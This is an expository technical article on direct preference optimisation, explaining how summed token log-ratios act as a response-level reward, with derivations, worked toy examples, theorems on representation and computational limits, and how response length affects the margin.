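# Sentence-level reward margins and summed token log-probabilities in preference learning

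## How a preference between two responses becomes a score and a margin

Preference learning is a late stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training then adjusts the model to favour responses like it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is the best-known way to do this without first building a second model to judge responses. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert names Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant. He attributes DPO's popularity to its simplicity, and adds that reinforcement learning performs slightly better in most careful comparisons.

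A person who marks a response as better judges it as a whole, but DPO scores a response by adding up one number for each word or word-piece. It isn't obvious that this sum can represent a judgement of the whole response, and researchers have done a good deal of work since 2023 to justify, fix or replace the sum.

### Tokens, probabilities and pairs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and that probability depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

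$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, $T$ the number of tokens, and $\pi$ the model. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so people usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has −4.61. The log-probability of the response is exactly the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

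A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked preferred and the other rejected. Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, one of the datasets Rafailov and colleagues used, contains about 170,000 conversations. Each ends with two machine-written replies and a label showing which one a person preferred. The label doesn't record how much better that reply was or which words in it led to the choice.

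To learn from such labels, one needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has some hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference in rewards:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

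The subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting a scorer to data then means choosing its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

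averaged over all pairs. The loss for one pair is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.31 when the preferred response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Adding 10 to both rewards changes none of these figures, a triviality on which the derivation of DPO turns out to depend.

### Two ways to give a response a number

The Bradley-Terry loss works with any scoring function. The older choice is an explicit reward model, which is a language model with one extra layer on top. After the model processes the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, its internal state at the end of the text is a vector, $h_{x,y}$. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this vector often comes from the end-of-sequence token, a special marker that closes the text. The extra layer takes the dot product of this vector and a learned vector $u$, which gives a single score for the whole response, $r(x,y)=\langle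 u,h_{x,y}\rangle$, that is not divided among its words.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that preceded DPO, developers first train such a scorer, called a reward model. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, a frozen copy made before preference training.

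DPO needs no extra layer. Its score, the implicit reward, comes from comparing the probability that the model under training gives a response with the probability that the reference model gives it, token by token:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(y),\qquad \ell_t(y)=\log\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $p_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, gives the $t$-th token, and $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the probability of the same token under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each $\ell_t(y)$ is a token log-ratio, which is positive if training has made that token more likely at that point in the text and negative if training has made it less likely. The coefficient $\beta$ converts log-ratios into units of reward and sets how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the reference. Applying the product rule above to each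 model shows that the sum of the token log-ratios equals the log-ratio of the two whole-response probabilities, so "the DPO reward" and "the summed score" refer to the same quantity. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025), which adapts DPO to models that describe images, writes out the log-probability token by token. In the code that Rafailov and colleagues published, the loss function receives one log-probability per response, already summed over tokens.

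Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the two kinds of scorer can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, so that they differ only in how they compute the score. This difference affects how well each handles new responses. The researchers compare scorers by accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half.

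### Where the summed score comes from

Rafailov and colleagues derive the log-ratio score from the RLHF objective, and the derivation is short enough to give in full.

RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that $\pi$ itself produces. Putting both terms under one average and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising

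$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model and tilts it towards high rewards:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best model.

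In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it runs over every possible response. The trick is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards with the same value and drops out when one subtracts them. What remains is a difference of two log-ratios. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, put the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, and the result is the DPO loss:

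$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\ell_t(y_w)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\ell_t(y_l)\Big)$$

Each log-ratio stands here as its sum over tokens, and $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the two responses.

A simple example shows how $\log Z$ cancels. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives them probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Let their rewards be 2 and 0, and let $\beta=1$. Then $Z=0.2e^2+0.8\approx2.28$, and the best model gives A a probability of 0.65 and B a probability of 0.35. The log-ratios are 1.18 and −0.82. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z\approx0.82$, so their difference is exactly 2, the true difference in reward.

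This only works because the constant depends on the prompt alone. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets up the same kind of optimisation one token at a time, which gives a constant that depends on both the prompt and the tokens written so far. Once two responses diverge, their constants differ at each later step and no longer cancel. Zeng and colleagues had to rewrite the problem to remove these constants, and their loss has an additional term, a difference between KL divergences summed along each response.

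A gradient step on the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaling both changes by $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$. This factor is large when the current scores rank the pair in the wrong order and shrinks towards zero as the preferred response's lead grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without it. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the same factor applies to every token, whether or not that token decided the comparison. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) see a basic mismatch here, since a model generates text through a series of local decisions while most preference losses treat each response as a single unit.

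### Achieved margin and target margin

The word "margin" has two uses in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. The achieved margin is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one:

$$m=\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)$$

The margin is a measurement that differs from pair to pair and changes during training. In DPO, it is the difference between two sums, which may well have different numbers of terms.

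A target margin is an amount that the loss subtracts from the achieved margin, usually written $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)$$

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses a single positive $\gamma$ for all pairs, which the developer picks before training. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula in this general form, with any score in place of $\hat r$, and lets $\gamma$ vary from one pair to the next. For an achieved margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 in plain DPO. With $\gamma=1$ it is 0.69, the same as for a tie in plain DPO, so training keeps pushing the two responses' scores apart for longer. The loss falls smoothly as the achieved margin grows, and it keeps falling past $\gamma$. A target margin changes how large a lead training aims for, and therefore the model that training produces, but it doesn't change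 how a given model scores a response.

### What "sentence-level" means

Zeng and colleagues describe DPO as working at the "sentence level", though they note in the same passage that responses typically run to several sentences. Fu and colleagues call DPO's objective "response-level" but also refer to its "sentence-level KL divergence". Nguyen and colleagues prefer "sequence-level". All these terms refer to a single score, or a single penalty, for the complete text.

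Other work uses "sentence-level" literally. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) splits a response at its grammatical sentence boundaries, scores each sentence, and combines the scores into a total. A "sentence-level" method may therefore give an eight-sentence response one score or eight, depending on the paper. It is safer to call the single score "response-level" and the eight scores "sentence-level".

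### A pair that the sum puts in the wrong order

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" The preferred response is "It is Canberra." The rejected response is "That is a good question. It is Sydney." Each word and each full stop counts as one token, and $\beta=1$. Partway through training, the token log-ratios are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
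|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 | 10 |
| Log-ratio of the city name | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Log-ratio of each other token | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Summed score | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Training has moved both city names the right way. "Canberra" is about two and a half times as likely as it was under the reference model, and "Sydney" about three quarters as likely. Even so, the rejected response has the higher score. The achieved margin is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, the predicted probability of preferring the right response is $\sigma(-0.3)\approx0.43$, and the loss is about 0.85. That is worse than the 0.69 with which DPO starts, when the trained model and the reference are still identical and every log-ratio is zero. (With the default of $\beta=0.1$ in the original DPO code the margin would be −0.03, smaller but still negative.)

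The two city names contribute 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 to the margin, in favour of the right answer. The other tokens add up to 0.3 in the preferred response and 1.8 in the rejected one, which contributes −1.5 and brings the margin to −0.3. This is partly because the wrong answer has nine ordinary tokens and the right answer has three. If this pair is in the training data, the next update will push the margin up, scaled by $\sigma(0.3)\approx0.57$, but this factor is the same for every token, including "Sydney" and the words in "That is a good question".

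A sum can also rank the two responses correctly. If the log-ratios of the ordinary tokens had stayed at zero, the scores would have been 0.9 and −0.3, which is the right order. Whether the order is right depends on the log-ratios that training produces.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from cases like this. Rafailov and colleagues keep the sum of token log-probabilities. Meng and colleagues average over tokens and add a target margin, which Sun and colleagues adjust for each pair. Others use a separate explicit reward model, or score a response sentence by sentence. Still others keep a sum but weight the tokens unequally, and *TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on sycophancy in autism-therapy dialogue, gives the usual reason, which is that irrelevant tokens dilute the gradient.

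## The case that a sum over tokens can express any preference between whole responses

With other log-ratios, the sum would have ranked the Canberra answer above the Sydney one, but a defender of DPO can make a much stronger claim. Under fairly mild conditions, for any reward assigned to complete responses, there is a language model whose summed scores differ between responses by exactly the difference in reward. This holds even if the reward depends on how the opening and the ending of a text fit together. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to determine how much we can learn from it about the models that people actually train.

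### Every reward has a matching model

Each token log-ratio in DPO depends on the prompt and on every earlier token. The word "not" can therefore raise the score of one response and lower the score of another, which it couldn't do if each word had a fixed value. The log-ratio of the end-of-text token depends on the entire text. All tokens have equal weight in the sum, as critics complain, but their log-ratios can differ enormously in size.

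Rafailov and colleagues state the general result as a theorem. Suppose that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every possible response a probability above zero. Then for any reward function $r(x,y)$ there is a model $\pi$ with

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$$

This is the rearranged formula from the derivation of DPO, and it holds for any reward. The score equals the reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by such a term, because such rewards predict the same preferences and lead RLHF to the same best model. So no one could infer the missing term from preference labels. The theorem also holds under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two responses.

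They also prove that only one reward in each set of equivalent rewards has the form of a log-ratio. Suppose two models, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, gave rewards that differed by $f(x)$, a function of the prompt alone. Then $\pi'(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response. Summing both sides over all responses gives $1=e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so $f(x)=0$ and the models are the same.

The requirement that probabilities add up to one thus fixes the zero point of the scores. If the reference model gives a response probability 0.9, that response can't score above $0.105\beta$, because its probability can't rise above 1. For it to be strongly preferred, the other responses have to score far below zero. The theorem allows this, since preferences depend only on differences between scores.

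### A reward that belongs only to the combination

The smallest interesting case has responses of two tokens, each either A or B. Let the reference model give each of the four responses AA, AB, BA and BB a probability of 0.25, and let $\beta=1$. The reward is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't, so neither letter is good or bad in itself.

A sum of fixed letter scores can't represent this reward, even if a letter can score differently in the first and second positions. AA and BB together use the same four scores as AB and BA together, so the two pairs must have equal totals, but the reward requires a total of 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

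DPO's sum does not have this problem. Here $Z=(e+1)/2\approx1.859$, and the ideal model gives each matching response a probability of 0.366 and each of the others 0.134. Responses that begin with A still have half the total probability, so the first token's log-ratio is 0 whichever letter it is. After an A, the probability of a second A rises from 0.5 under the reference model to 0.366/0.5 = 0.731, a log-ratio of 0.380, and the probability of a B falls from 0.5 to 0.269, a log-ratio of −0.620. The matching responses therefore score 0.380 in total and the others −0.620, a difference of exactly 1.

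The second term contains all the information about the match, which is possible because it is conditional on the first letter. The same applies to longer texts. If the last paragraph of a story contradicts the first, that contradiction can lower the log-ratios of the words in the last paragraph, even though the same words would be fine at the end of a different story.

### Each term looks ahead

Now change the reward, so that only AA earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The constant becomes $Z=(e+3)/4\approx1.430$, and the ideal model has these log-ratios:

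| Response | Reward | First log-ratio | Second log-ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0.263 | 0.380 | 0.643 |
| AB | 0 | 0.263 | −0.620 | −0.357 |
| BA | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| BB | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |

AA scores exactly 1 higher than each of the other responses, as it should. But the first A already contributes 0.263, before the second token determines whether the response is AA or AB.

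Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain where this early credit comes from. They treat writing as a series of decisions, in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the choice. Each unfinished text has a value $V$, which measures how much reward lies ahead. When the reward arrives only at the end of the response, the value works out as

$$V(x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

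where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the text. With a large $\beta$ this is close to the ordinary average reward of those completions, and with a small $\beta$ it moves towards the reward of the best one. For the ideal model, each token's contribution to the score is then

$$\beta\,\ell_t=r_t+V(x,y_{\le t})-V(x,y_{<t})$$

Here $r_t$ is any reward that arrives with the token itself, and the value of a finished response is zero because no further reward can follow. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage of a choice, which is how much the choice improves on the reward expected before it was made.

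In the example, the empty text has a value of 0.357. A text that begins with A has a value of 0.620, since half of its continuations receive the reward, and one that begins with B has a value of 0. The term for the first A is therefore 0.620 − 0.357 = 0.263. The term for the second A is the reward of 1 minus the value of 0.620, which is 0.380. Adding the terms along a response cancels each intermediate value, because it is added once and subtracted once. The sum is the total reward minus the value of the empty text. The value of the empty text is $\beta\log Z(x)$, the same constant as before.

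On this reading, a token-by-token score need not be short-sighted, but its individual terms don't reliably show which parts of a response are good. AB and BA are equally worthless and have equal sums, yet the first letter of AB gets positive credit. The split also depends on the reference model, even when the responses and their rewards stay the same. Suppose the first letter is still a coin toss, but after an A the reference model writes a second A only 1% of the time. AA still leads AB by exactly 1, but the first A now gets 0.008 and the second 0.983.

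Preference labels don't determine how a reward is divided among tokens. Any function of the text so far can be used to change the token rewards without changing the comparison between two complete responses to the same prompt, as long as the function is zero for every finished text. Each token's reward increases by the change in the function at that token, and these increases add up to the same total for both responses. Rafailov and colleagues show in the 2024 paper that, for such pairs, DPO can represent the preferences that arise from any token-level rewards. It always expresses them as advantages.

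The same paper has some evidence that trained models behave somewhat like the ideal one. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. They then planted two errors in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing a salary of 38 thousand to 250 thousand and an entry-level position to a management position. Both errors stood out in the token scores, and the scores elsewhere stayed much the same, even though every training label had applied to a whole summary. The researchers describe this as a qualitative observation and ask for a larger study. The planted errors are also easy to detect from token scores, because each contradicts the post at a particular word.

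The other test used beam search, which generates text by keeping several partial responses at each step and extending the most probable ones. If the log-ratios reflect how good the finished response is likely to be, partial responses with higher probability under the trained model should tend to lead to better full ones. Keeping five partial responses instead of one raised win rates against the preferred summaries by 10 to 15% on 256 unseen posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Beyond five, the summaries became far longer and the win rates dropped. This pattern fits a search over a learned reward that is useful up to a point and then misleading, but it doesn't show that each token's log-ratio equals the advantage under the reward people had in mind.

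### What the theorem needs

The condition on the reference model is the easiest to meet. Language models compute next-token probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero, so every response has some probability. A reference model that gives a good response a probability of $10^{-60}$ satisfies the theorem, though in practice it will never produce that response. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using preference pairs sampled from the reference model. When the pairs come from elsewhere, they first train a reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the source of the pairs.

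A more serious problem is that the derivation lets $\pi$ be any probability distribution over responses, whereas a real model has a fixed number of parameters and does a limited amount of computation per token. An explicit reward model is a finite network too, so it can't compute every reward function either. But the implicit scorer must also get its scores from next-token probabilities that add up to one at every step.

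The proof that each reward has only one matching model also assumes that the probabilities of all finite responses add up to one. Some settings of a language model's parameters give it a positive probability of never ending its response, so the sum is less than one and the proof fails. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) note in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that ordinary training on finished texts discourages this. The DPO loss by itself does not. If a model shifts half its probability to text that never stops, halving the probability of every finite response, each summed score falls by $0.69\beta$, but every achieved margin stays the same, and so does the loss.

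The largest gap is between a suitable model existing and a finite dataset being able to identify it. In the two-letter example, if the data compare only AA with AB and people prefer AA 73% of the time, any model that writes A after A with a probability of 0.731 fits the labels as well as possible. The probability of starting with A doesn't affect the loss, because both responses start with A and its log-ratio cancels. If A and B are equally likely after B, AA outscores BA by about 5 when the probability of starting with A is 0.99, but BA outscores AA by about 4.2 when it is 0.01.

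Many models can fit the training pairs, and the starting point, the network and the optimiser determine which one training produces. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues concede that how close the learned advantages come to the true ones depends on the training data. The theorem doesn't rule out a scorer that fits every training pair but fails on reworded versions of the same responses, a failure that Razin and colleagues observed.

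### When the whole is easy to score and the next token is not

The match between whole-response scores and token-by-token probabilities extends beyond DPO. An autoregressive model writes token by token, while an energy-based model gives each complete text a single score, which must then be converted into a probability. Starting from the chain rule, *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) establishes a one-to-one correspondence between the two, and identifies it as a special case of the equation that links values and choices in reinforcement learning. But the correspondence holds "in function space", which means between mathematical functions, and two functions that determine each other can differ hugely in how long they take to compute.

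The objection that Lin and colleagues raise starts from this difference. They use the following logical formula to illustrate a class of problems in which checking an answer is easy and finding one can be very hard:

$$(A_1\lor\lnot A_2\lor A_3)\land(A_1\lor\lnot A_4)$$

Suppose a response consists of four digits, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and earns a reward of 1 if it makes a given logical formula with four variables true, and 0 otherwise. Checking that a response such as 1101 makes the formula true is quick. Finding the ideal log-ratio of the first digit, with a uniform reference model and $\beta=1$, requires going through the completions. All eight responses that start with 1 make the formula true, but only three of the eight that start with 0 do, so the log-ratios are 0.220 for a first digit of 1 and −0.283 for 0. With 300 variables, checking a response is still quick, but each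 first digit has about $10^{90}$ completions.

Lin and colleagues prove this by constructing distributions in which the score of a complete string is easy to compute, but the next-token probabilities are hard to compute or even approximate. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, the number of parameters an autoregressive model needs to fit such a distribution grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. More data or longer training doesn't help, because the limit applies even to the best possible parameters. They suggest energy-based models as one alternative, though these can't sample text efficiently. An explicit reward model makes a similar trade-off, since it doesn't have to divide its score into next-token probabilities.

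*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a more intuitive example in its appendix, using documents that each state a large number and then its prime factors. A program can produce such documents quickly by picking two random primes and multiplying them, but an autoregressive model has to write the large number first and then factor it. If factoring is as hard as people believe, every efficient autoregressive model gets the distribution of long documents almost entirely wrong.

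*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to the situation in DPO, because it starts from a given language model and a quick yes-or-no test of its responses. If P ≠ NP (the usual assumption that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve), then for some pairs of model and test, no efficient autoregressive model can write all the responses that pass and no others. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) similarly finds that conditioning exactly on a property of the complete text can be hard even when next-token probabilities are easy to compute. DPO's ideal model is a softer version of such conditioning, since it makes high-reward responses more probable but keeps the others possible.

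A problem that is hard in the worst case can be easier in other cases. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes a favourable case, in which a sampler turns random numbers into texts in alphabetical order. All texts that share a beginning then come from one unbroken interval of random numbers. Two binary searches find the ends of the interval, and its length gives the probability of the beginning. The ratio of two such lengths gives the probability of the next token. Language models in general have no such shortcut. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) says that an autoregressive model replaces the intractable probabilities with learned ones, which may or may not be close.

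How much this hurts a scorer depends on how large the rewards are relative to $\beta$. If $r/\beta$ ranges only from 0 to 1, then $e^{r/\beta}$ ranges from 1 to 2.7, and ten thousand sampled completions are enough to estimate its average to within about 1%. Very rare good completions hardly affect the average, so missing them does little harm. But if $\beta=0.1$ and a good completion's reward is 3 higher than a bad one's, the good completion counts $e^{30}$ (about ten trillion) times as much. A completion that the reference model would write once in a trillion attempts can then dominate the average, and sampling will almost certainly miss it.

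When rewards are modest, a model that can divide but can't factor could still come very close to the ideal token log-ratios for a factoring task. Suppose the prompt is a 200-digit product of two primes and the response is one 100-digit factor, with a reward of 1 for a correct factor, $\beta=1$, and a reference model that guesses digits evenly. The ideal log-ratios are close to zero for nearly the whole response, since even fifty correct digits leave almost no chance of guessing the rest. At the last digit, a single division shows whether the number is a factor. The correct digit has a log-ratio of 0.84 and each wrong one has −0.16, a difference of exactly 1. The correct digit just before it has a log-ratio of 0.14.

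### Recognising cycles without being able to find them

Lin and colleagues conclude that the probabilities of an efficient autoregressive model can't verify answers to such hard problems, while Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can verify correct answers without learning to produce them. The two claims are compatible because they define verification differently. Lin and colleagues require the model to give every correct string a positive probability and every other string a probability of exactly zero. Razin and colleagues require every correct response to outscore every incorrect one by at least some margin $\delta$, where the score is based on the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. An incorrect response can therefore still have a high probability, as long as training hasn't raised it too much.

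Their theorem concerns a suspicion about DPO-style scorers. An implicit reward model is also a text generator, and raising a response's score means raising its probability. If producing correct answers is harder than checking them, one might expect the double role to hold the scorer back. Razin and colleagues show that verification with a margin of $\delta$ is possible even when

$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\le\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)\cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

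Here each side refers to the total probability of all correct responses to the prompt. To see why the bound holds, we can build the model by multiplying the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving the incorrect ones unchanged, and dividing everything by the new total. The reward margin between correct and incorrect responses is then exactly $\delta$. Because the new total is at least 1, the combined probability of the correct responses grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, and $\delta$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the new model can be a perfect verifier and still produce a correct answer no more than 2.7 times in a billion. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, and the model is still wrong almost every time.

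A corollary extends this to problems of growing size. Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its chance of a correct answer shrinks no faster than the inverse of a polynomial in the prompt's length, so a manageable number of attempts will usually produce a correct answer. If the reference model isn't an efficient generator, an implicit reward model can verify perfectly without becoming an efficient generator.

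Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along existing connections in a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. Each prompt described a network with at least one such cycle. Both responses listed all its points in some order, but only the preferred one was a valid cycle. The researchers trained implicit and explicit scorers from the same model, Pythia-1B, with three random seeds each.

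| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on unseen pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit scorers did slightly better than the explicit ones at telling valid cycles from invalid ones, even though they never generated a valid cycle for any network in the training or test data. This rules out the idea that an implicit reward model must learn to solve a problem before it can judge solutions. Several groups have found that implicit scorers do worse than explicit ones on other tasks, but that must have another cause.

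The theorem doesn't resolve the objection about computation because, like the representation theorem, it allows $\pi$ to be any distribution over texts, even one whose next-token probabilities no network of reasonable size could compute. The experiment shows that a small network can get close on one hard problem, but that problem suits a sum over tokens rather well. An invalid route must include at least one step between two unconnected points, and a model can lower the score at the token where that step appears without looking ahead, as long as it can move the probability elsewhere. An argument that fails as a whole even though each step looks sound would be a harder test.

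## How response length enters the sum

The representation theorem applies to responses of any length, so under the ideal model, two responses with the same reward have the same summed score even if one has ten times as many tokens. In practice, though, models tend to give longer answers after DPO training, and in 2024 some researchers attributed part of this increase to summing token log-probabilities. They disagree about the mechanism, and researchers more widely disagree even about whether a sum favours long or short responses.

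### Log-probabilities fall with length, but log-ratios need not

Much of the confusion about whether length raises or lowers the sum comes from treating two different sums as one. A sum of raw log-probabilities, with no reference model, falls as a text gets longer because every token has a probability below 1 and so a negative log-probability. Suppose a translation model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping before writing anything. The empty translation then has a log-probability of −6.9. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, scores lower, at −7.1.

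Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found that this happens in real translation systems. Such systems normally use beam search, which can miss the most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that always finds it. Adding tokens can't raise a partial translation's score, so the search can discard any partial translation that scores below a complete one. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the most probable German translation was empty, and for sentences of more than 40 tokens it was almost always empty. BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with the exact search. Ruling out translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence helped only slightly, because many of the most probable remaining translations were still far too short.

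According to *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026), tokens near the end of a response have higher log-probabilities on average than tokens near the beginning. The summed log-probability therefore keeps falling as the response gets longer, but more slowly.

DPO sums each token's log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, so a token with a probability of 0.7 under both contributes nothing to the score. Extra tokens can raise or lower the total, depending on whether their log-ratios are positive or negative. The table below shows the achieved margin for $\beta=0.1$, assuming that each response's average log-ratio per token stays the same whatever its length.

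| Average log-ratio, preferred / rejected | 300 tokens against 100 | 200 against 200 | 100 against 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 / 0.03 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| −0.03 / −0.05 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 / −0.05 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If both averages are positive, extra length raises a response's sum, so a long rejected response can score higher than a short preferred one. If both are negative, extra length lowers the sum. If training has raised the probabilities of the preferred response's tokens and lowered those of the rejected response's tokens, extra tokens in either response widen the margin.

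Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, holds that the sum favours shorter responses and that standard DPO implicitly penalises verbosity. The sum of raw log-probabilities does favour shorter responses, but it doesn't always do so after the reference model's log-probabilities are subtracted. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, warns that the margin grows with the number of tokens, but the table shows that this isn't always true either.

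### Long answers score well with the model that wrote them

In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) plotted the running sum of log-ratios for 32 solutions to a single problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They sampled the solutions from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, and used Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the reference. All 32 sums rose with the number of tokens, and longer solutions tended to finish higher. Wrong solutions to such problems are usually longer than correct ones, so Yang and colleagues consider the sum an unreliable way to choose between solutions.

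We can expect a climb like this because the log-ratio, averaged over the tokens the trained model might write next, equals the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which is never negative. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each step, and the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the reference model gives each 0.5. Their log-ratios are 0.18 and −0.22. The average per token is 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22, or about 0.02, in text the trained model writes, and about −0.02 in text the reference model writes. After 500 tokens, the expected totals are roughly 10 and −10.

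So the same scorer can favour long texts from one source and short texts from another, even if nobody has rewarded it for length. A claim about the direction of the length effect is incomplete without the source of the responses.

### How much longer the answers get

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on two datasets in which people only slightly favoured longer responses. In Anthropic's dialogues, the preferred replies average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models' answers were about twice as long on average as the responses in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ gave longer answers.

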